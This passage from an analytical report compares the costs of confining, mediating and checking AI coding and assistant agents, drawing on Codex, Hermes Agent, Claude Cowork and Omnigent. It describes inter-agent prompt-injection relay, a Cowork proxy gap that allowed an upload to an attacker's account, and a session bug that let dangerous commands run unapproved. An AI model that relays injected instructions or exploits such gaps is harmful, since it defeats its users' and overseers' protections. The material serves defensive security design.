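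Green makes this prediction even about Muse, Meta's personal agent, whose design he considers careful. Muse runs in a container and cannot access the user's credentials. Classifiers outside the container assess its actions, and a separate component with fixed rules makes the final decision. All of this could work as intended and the agent could still pass on a message it should have ignored.

Confinement doesn't prevent this attack, because no agent has to leave its sandbox. Central mediation is a partial solution. Multi-CaMeL, for example, rejects any instruction between agents that depends on a tool's output, which would keep hostile text in one agent's inbox from becoming an instruction to another. But people want a personal assistant partly so that it can act on what others write, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting. A rule that refused every such request would stop the attack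 but also prevent the assistant from doing much of its work.

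## What each approach costs to build and maintain

The evidence suggests that a check is easy to add but never finished. A sandbox can take a lot of work to build, though developers can use an existing one instead. Once in daily use, a sandbox also needs adjusting so that ordinary work can continue.

### Building a sandbox or borrowing one

The best evidence on how much work each approach takes to build comes from *Harness Engineering*, the source-code study of eleven coding agents. It lists native sandboxes, which a harness sets up itself using operating system features, among the parts that take the most code. Codex has the most ambitious one, which covers Linux, macOS and Windows.

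The study's researchers now describe a sandbox as a choice about where to spend effort on safety. In the first edition, in April 2026, they thought sandboxing was structurally linked to an agent's size, because the two largest of the eight agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, were also the two with native sandboxes for all three operating systems. They withdrew that interpretation after adding Hermes Agent, OpenCode and Pi in July, because Hermes Agent and OpenCode are about as large as Gemini CLI but have no operating-system isolation of their own.

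| Agent | Approximate lines of code | Isolation for commands | Other safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1,120,000 | Native | Written rules, hooks, a reviewing model |
| Hermes Agent | 642,000 | Six execution options; no isolation on the local one | Scanning text and skills for attacks, command patterns |
| OpenCode | 578,000 | None | Parsing commands to grant narrow permissions |
| Gemini CLI | 568,000 (April) | Native, using programs the system supplies | Approval modes with a policy for each |
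| Mistral Vibe | 63,000 | None | Permissions by command, file and web address |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 5,000 | Optional Docker, Singularity or bubblewrap | Limits on cost and steps |

Large harnesses don't always have sandboxes, as the two counterexamples show. Total size is also a poor measure of how much effort goes into safety, because it includes unrelated code. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is user interfaces and other client software, and Codex's total includes a voice feature.

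The study describes the size of native sandboxes only as "multi-thousand-line". Hermes Agent's command-approval module alone has 3,200 lines, so a mature set of checks may not be much smaller than a sandbox.

Reusing an existing sandbox takes far less work than writing one. Gemini CLI needed less sandbox code than Codex because it calls programs that the operating system already provides. Anthropic published the sandbox that Claude Code uses, and an optional extension adds it to Pi. Even Mini-SWE-Agent, whose core is about 100 lines, can run its commands in Docker.

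*Harness Engineering* recommends approval modes for developer tools and reserves operating-system sandboxing for company-wide, shared or automated use. The effort a sandbox takes is a weak reason for this division if a small project can use an existing one, particularly since developer tools also read files written by strangers. Speed is also a weak reason, because Sandlock added only about 5 milliseconds to a command.

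### How Hermes Agent's checks grew

A basic check takes little code. Pi's example permission gate, which detects dangerous commands and asks the user to confirm them, is about 80 lines long. Such a gate can grow much larger, as it has in Hermes Agent.

In March 2026, Nous Research listed five layers of defence on Hermes Agent's security page. By mid-April, Nous Research listed seven, and in the current version of the page, Nous Research lists eight. Other counts from the same page also changed:

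| On the security page | March | April | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of defence | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Rows describing dangerous commands | 15 | 28 | 32 |
| Settings for command approval | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Execution options | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed security flags for Docker | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The number of layers is a loose measure, because a newly listed layer may describe existing code. For example, the March page already described a block on requests to private network addresses but did not list it as a layer.

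The page also lags behind the software. In April, the source file, Hermes Agent's *Dangerous command approval* (2026), contained 44 patterns, including five for destructive Git commands. None of the 28 rows on the page mentioned Git.

The source file is therefore better evidence of upkeep. By July, *Harness Engineering* counted 47 patterns, plus 12 "hardline" patterns that apply even when the user has turned prompts off. That is an increase of about a third. Over the same three months, Hermes Agent's *Dangerous command approval* nearly quadrupled, from about 39,000 characters to 145,000.

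Some of that growth is comments, but much of the new code handles things other than the patterns themselves, such as the user's own rules and parallel sessions. Parallel sessions used to share one setting that recorded whether anyone was there to answer a prompt. One session could change it while another was working, which could let a dangerous command run unapproved. The fix gave each session its own setting.

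Some of the upkeep has little to do with attackers. Seven of the 44 patterns in April kept the agent from stopping or wrongly starting its own gateway, the program that connects it to chat services. Hermes Agent now has a separate guard for this, which refuses commands that would kill every Python process, because the gateway is one. On macOS, the guard also refuses two commands for registering background jobs, whatever the job is, so an operator has to use another terminal to set up an unrelated job.

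False alarms also create work. Hermes Agent scans instruction files and blocks those that appear to contain a prompt injection. In April the same rule applied to SOUL.md, the file in which a user describes the assistant's character, so the scanner could block a file that quoted an attack phrase to warn against it. Hermes Agent now loads the user's own SOUL.md with a warning instead of blocking it, but Nous Research kept the block for SOUL.md files in installed profiles that somebody else wrote.

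Maintainers also remove checks. The March and April versions included Tirith, a third-party tool that scanned commands for deceptive web addresses, among other things, but Nous Research has since dropped it. The built-in detector now looks for invisible characters and for secrets in uploads. The security page no longer lists a check for look-alike addresses in shell commands.

#### What vulnerability counts add

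OpenClaw's 647 published advisories, as of August 2026, suggest a heavy maintenance load, because somebody had to assess each report. The advisories cover the whole product, so they don't measure the upkeep of checks alone. More people also look for flaws in a popular open-source project, which raises the count.

A low number of advisories can also understate the maintenance work. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-9367* rates a flaw in Hermes Agent's command detector 6.9 out of 10 for severity, but Nous Research now fixes flaws of this kind as ordinary bugs, without an advisory.

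### Why one new tool can need many rules

Checks multiply partly because each one covers a single route. Suppose an agent has m tools, any of which could reach n things worth protecting, such as a credentials folder or the company's internal network. In the simplest case, the number of pieces someone has to write and maintain is:

- m × n for per-surface checks, with one check for each tool and each protected thing;
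- m + n for central mediation, with one description of each tool's actions and one policy for each protected thing;
- n for confinement, with one restriction for each protected thing that applies to every tool in the sandbox.

A system with five tools and six protected things needs 30 checks, 11 descriptions or 6 restrictions, depending on the approach. Adding a sixth tool requires six more checks, one more description or no new restrictions.

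Real agents are less regular, since some tools can't reach some resources and several tools may share one check. Confinement's low number also applies only to things the operating system recognizes, such as files and network addresses, so a sandbox rule can't protect just the part of an email that mentions a merger.

Hermes Agent's treatment of private network addresses comes close to the first case. Its security page uses seven rows to explain what happens under the default setting when different tools try to open such an address. Four rows describe refusals, and the other three describe routes that stay open, including the shell and some uses of the browser. A sandbox without a route to the private network would block these addresses for every tool inside it.

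The tool that runs Python scripts created a new route that the command patterns do not cover, because a script can delete files without issuing a shell command. Nous Research added an approval step for the whole script in sessions that arrive through chat services. Sessions on the user's own computer skip that step, with a list of exceptions.

### Confinement also needs upkeep

Hermes Agent's Docker settings changed over the same months, mostly to make ordinary software work. In March, the containers ran without any of the special privileges that Linux normally gives the root account. By April, Nous Research had restored three, because package managers need to change who owns a file and the root account needs to write to shared folders. It later relaxed a rule against running programs from one temporary folder, because some container images need to run programs there.

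These repairs fit Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default denial, since users complain when a sandbox is too strict but may never notice a gap in a denylist. However, complaints come mainly from people who want fewer restrictions, so a sandbox can loosen steadily unless somebody also tests what it should block.

Native sandboxes also need maintenance. OpenAI demoted Landlock to a fallback in Codex and, since mid-2026, has compiled its own copy of bubblewrap, so fixes to the original reach Codex users only when OpenAI updates its copy. Codex also keeps a list of folders that stay read-only inside a writable project, such as the one where Git stores its settings. Somebody has to extend that list when another sensitive folder comes into use.

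A team that uses a sandbox still has to maintain checks. Gemini CLI has a native sandbox, but its releases between April and July focused mainly on hardening its policy engine and the way it installs extensions, according to *Harness Engineering*.

#### Running a virtual machine on every desktop

Strong confinement can create work for developers after release, as it did with Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Companies that considered buying Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside it, and Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for this conversation with customers.

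Running the agent loop inside a virtual machine also made the product less reliable, because the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic fixed this by moving the loop to the host.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Some needed programs on the host, and inside the virtual machine the servers were harder to audit and updates to the virtual machine could break them.

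Anthropic thus solved two of these three problems by moving software out of the virtual machine. A strict boundary is easy to maintain only while the product fits inside it. When it doesn't, developers must either maintain workarounds inside the boundary or shrink the boundary, which passes work to somebody else. In this case, administrators now have to decide which local tool servers to trust.

### Keeping a mediator connected

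A central mediator adds little delay, with decisions taking 32 microseconds in the test by Hegelich and colleagues. Most of the work is in connecting it to everything it must control. An idea of how much work this takes comes from Omnigent, a program Databricks released in June 2026 to run other companies' agents behind one interface, with one set of policies.

According to *Harness Engineering*, Omnigent has 23 adapters for different agents. It enforces its policies through whatever extension points each vendor provides, such as hooks in Claude Code, and refuses an action if a check fails to complete. Databricks also built a test suite that checks, among other things, whether an adapter denies what the policy forbids. The developers have verified four adapters in live runs, and the abilities listed for the rest are best-effort declarations. Enforcing one policy across all of these agents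 therefore requires keeping 23 adapters working, and a vendor update can break any of them.

Shared conventions reduce this work. Codex has adopted almost the same names for its hook events as Claude Code, so a mediator that supports one needs less new code to support the other. Codex also makes its command rules easier to maintain by letting each rule include examples of commands it should and should not match. For instance, a rule that allows `git status` can list `git push` as a command it must not match. Codex tests these examples whenever it loads the rule, so it catches a careless edit before using the rule.

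Omnigent also needed a sandbox, and its developers duplicated much of what Codex already had, with separate mechanisms for Linux, macOS and Windows. Omnigent wraps Claude Code in that sandbox but lets Codex use its own. *Harness Engineering* takes this as evidence that isolation is hard to turn into a shared service, though its account of Anthropic's reusable sandbox suggests otherwise. Sharing seems to work better when a harness adopts an existing sandbox than when an outside program has to impose one on a harness that already has its own.

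### Why standard parts held up better than custom ones

Anthropic prefers established components to custom ones, which also affects where it spends its review time. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, it focused its review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is narrower than it looks. It rests mainly on one failure, in which Cowork's network proxy allowed an upload to an attacker's Anthropic account. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same list of approved addresses would have allowed it too. The upload got through because Anthropic made a mistaken assumption about an approved address for its own service, which testing by other companies would not have exposed.

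Custom parts are also harder to get right. A virtual machine has to isolate its guest from the host, which is the same task for every customer, but the code around it has to enforce what a particular product should allow. For example, Cowork must check that a file is inside the folder the user selected. A link inside that folder can point to a file elsewhere, so Anthropic says the software must follow the link before checking the path. Every product that mounts a user's files has some version of this problem, and buying a stronger virtual machine doesn't solve it.

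Standard parts are not always strong enough, as Schneier's example of an off-the-shelf virtual machine suggests. But a team that uses standard isolation can spend its limited reviewing time on the few hundred or few thousand lines of code that only it will ever test.

### Who does the work

| Strategy | Agent's developers | Administrator or operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Build or adapt the sandbox and keep it compatible | Chooses folders and addresses; makes up for lost monitoring | Waits for it to start; does without blocked tools |
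| Central mediation | Describe each tool and maintain its connection | Writes policies and approves new destinations | Loses tasks that the policies can't accommodate |
| Per-surface checks | Add patterns, exceptions and fixes | Reviews lists of permitted and forbidden commands | Answers prompts and waits for retries |

According to Anthropic's comparison of its own products, Claude Code's sandbox starts with little delay, but its users must be able to interpret shell commands. Cowork takes longer to start because it boots a full virtual machine, but its users don't need that skill.

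Confinement can also produce approval prompts. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026), OpenShell in NemoClaw blocks any connection to an unlisted host and asks the operator to approve it. The prompt shows the host, the port and the program making the request. Approvals survive a restart, but deleting and recreating the sandbox erases them. An operator who often recreates the sandbox must either approve the same connections each time or add them to the permanent policy.

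Nous Research has shifted some of the work of reviewing commands from users to software. In April, Hermes Agent by default asked the user about every command that matched a dangerous pattern. Now a second model reviews those commands first and refers only uncertain cases to the user. Hermes Agent can also search past approvals and suggest commands to allow permanently, though it never suggests destructive ones. People quickly stop reading approval prompts, so showing fewer of them probably improves security as well as convenience.

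Someone still has to review the resulting list, and Nous Research recommends auditing it periodically. It also warns that a running session may keep applying an entry after the user deletes it. Anyone who removes an entry for safety reasons should therefore restart the agent.

The operator of a personal assistant is usually also its user, and may have no experience as an administrator. For example, if the owner approves a new contact from inside the official Hermes Agent Docker container using Docker's default account, Hermes Agent cannot read the approval file and ignores the approval without any message. Adding one option to the command fixes this, but the owner has to know about it.

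Maintenance can also stop. Aider, one of the earliest coding agents, received only 18 code changes between April and July 2026 as volunteers took over its upkeep. A denylist in such a project would soon miss new tools and commands. A container around the agent would continue to enforce the same limits. The companies behind the operating system would keep fixing the kernel for all their customers, but someone would still have to install the updates.
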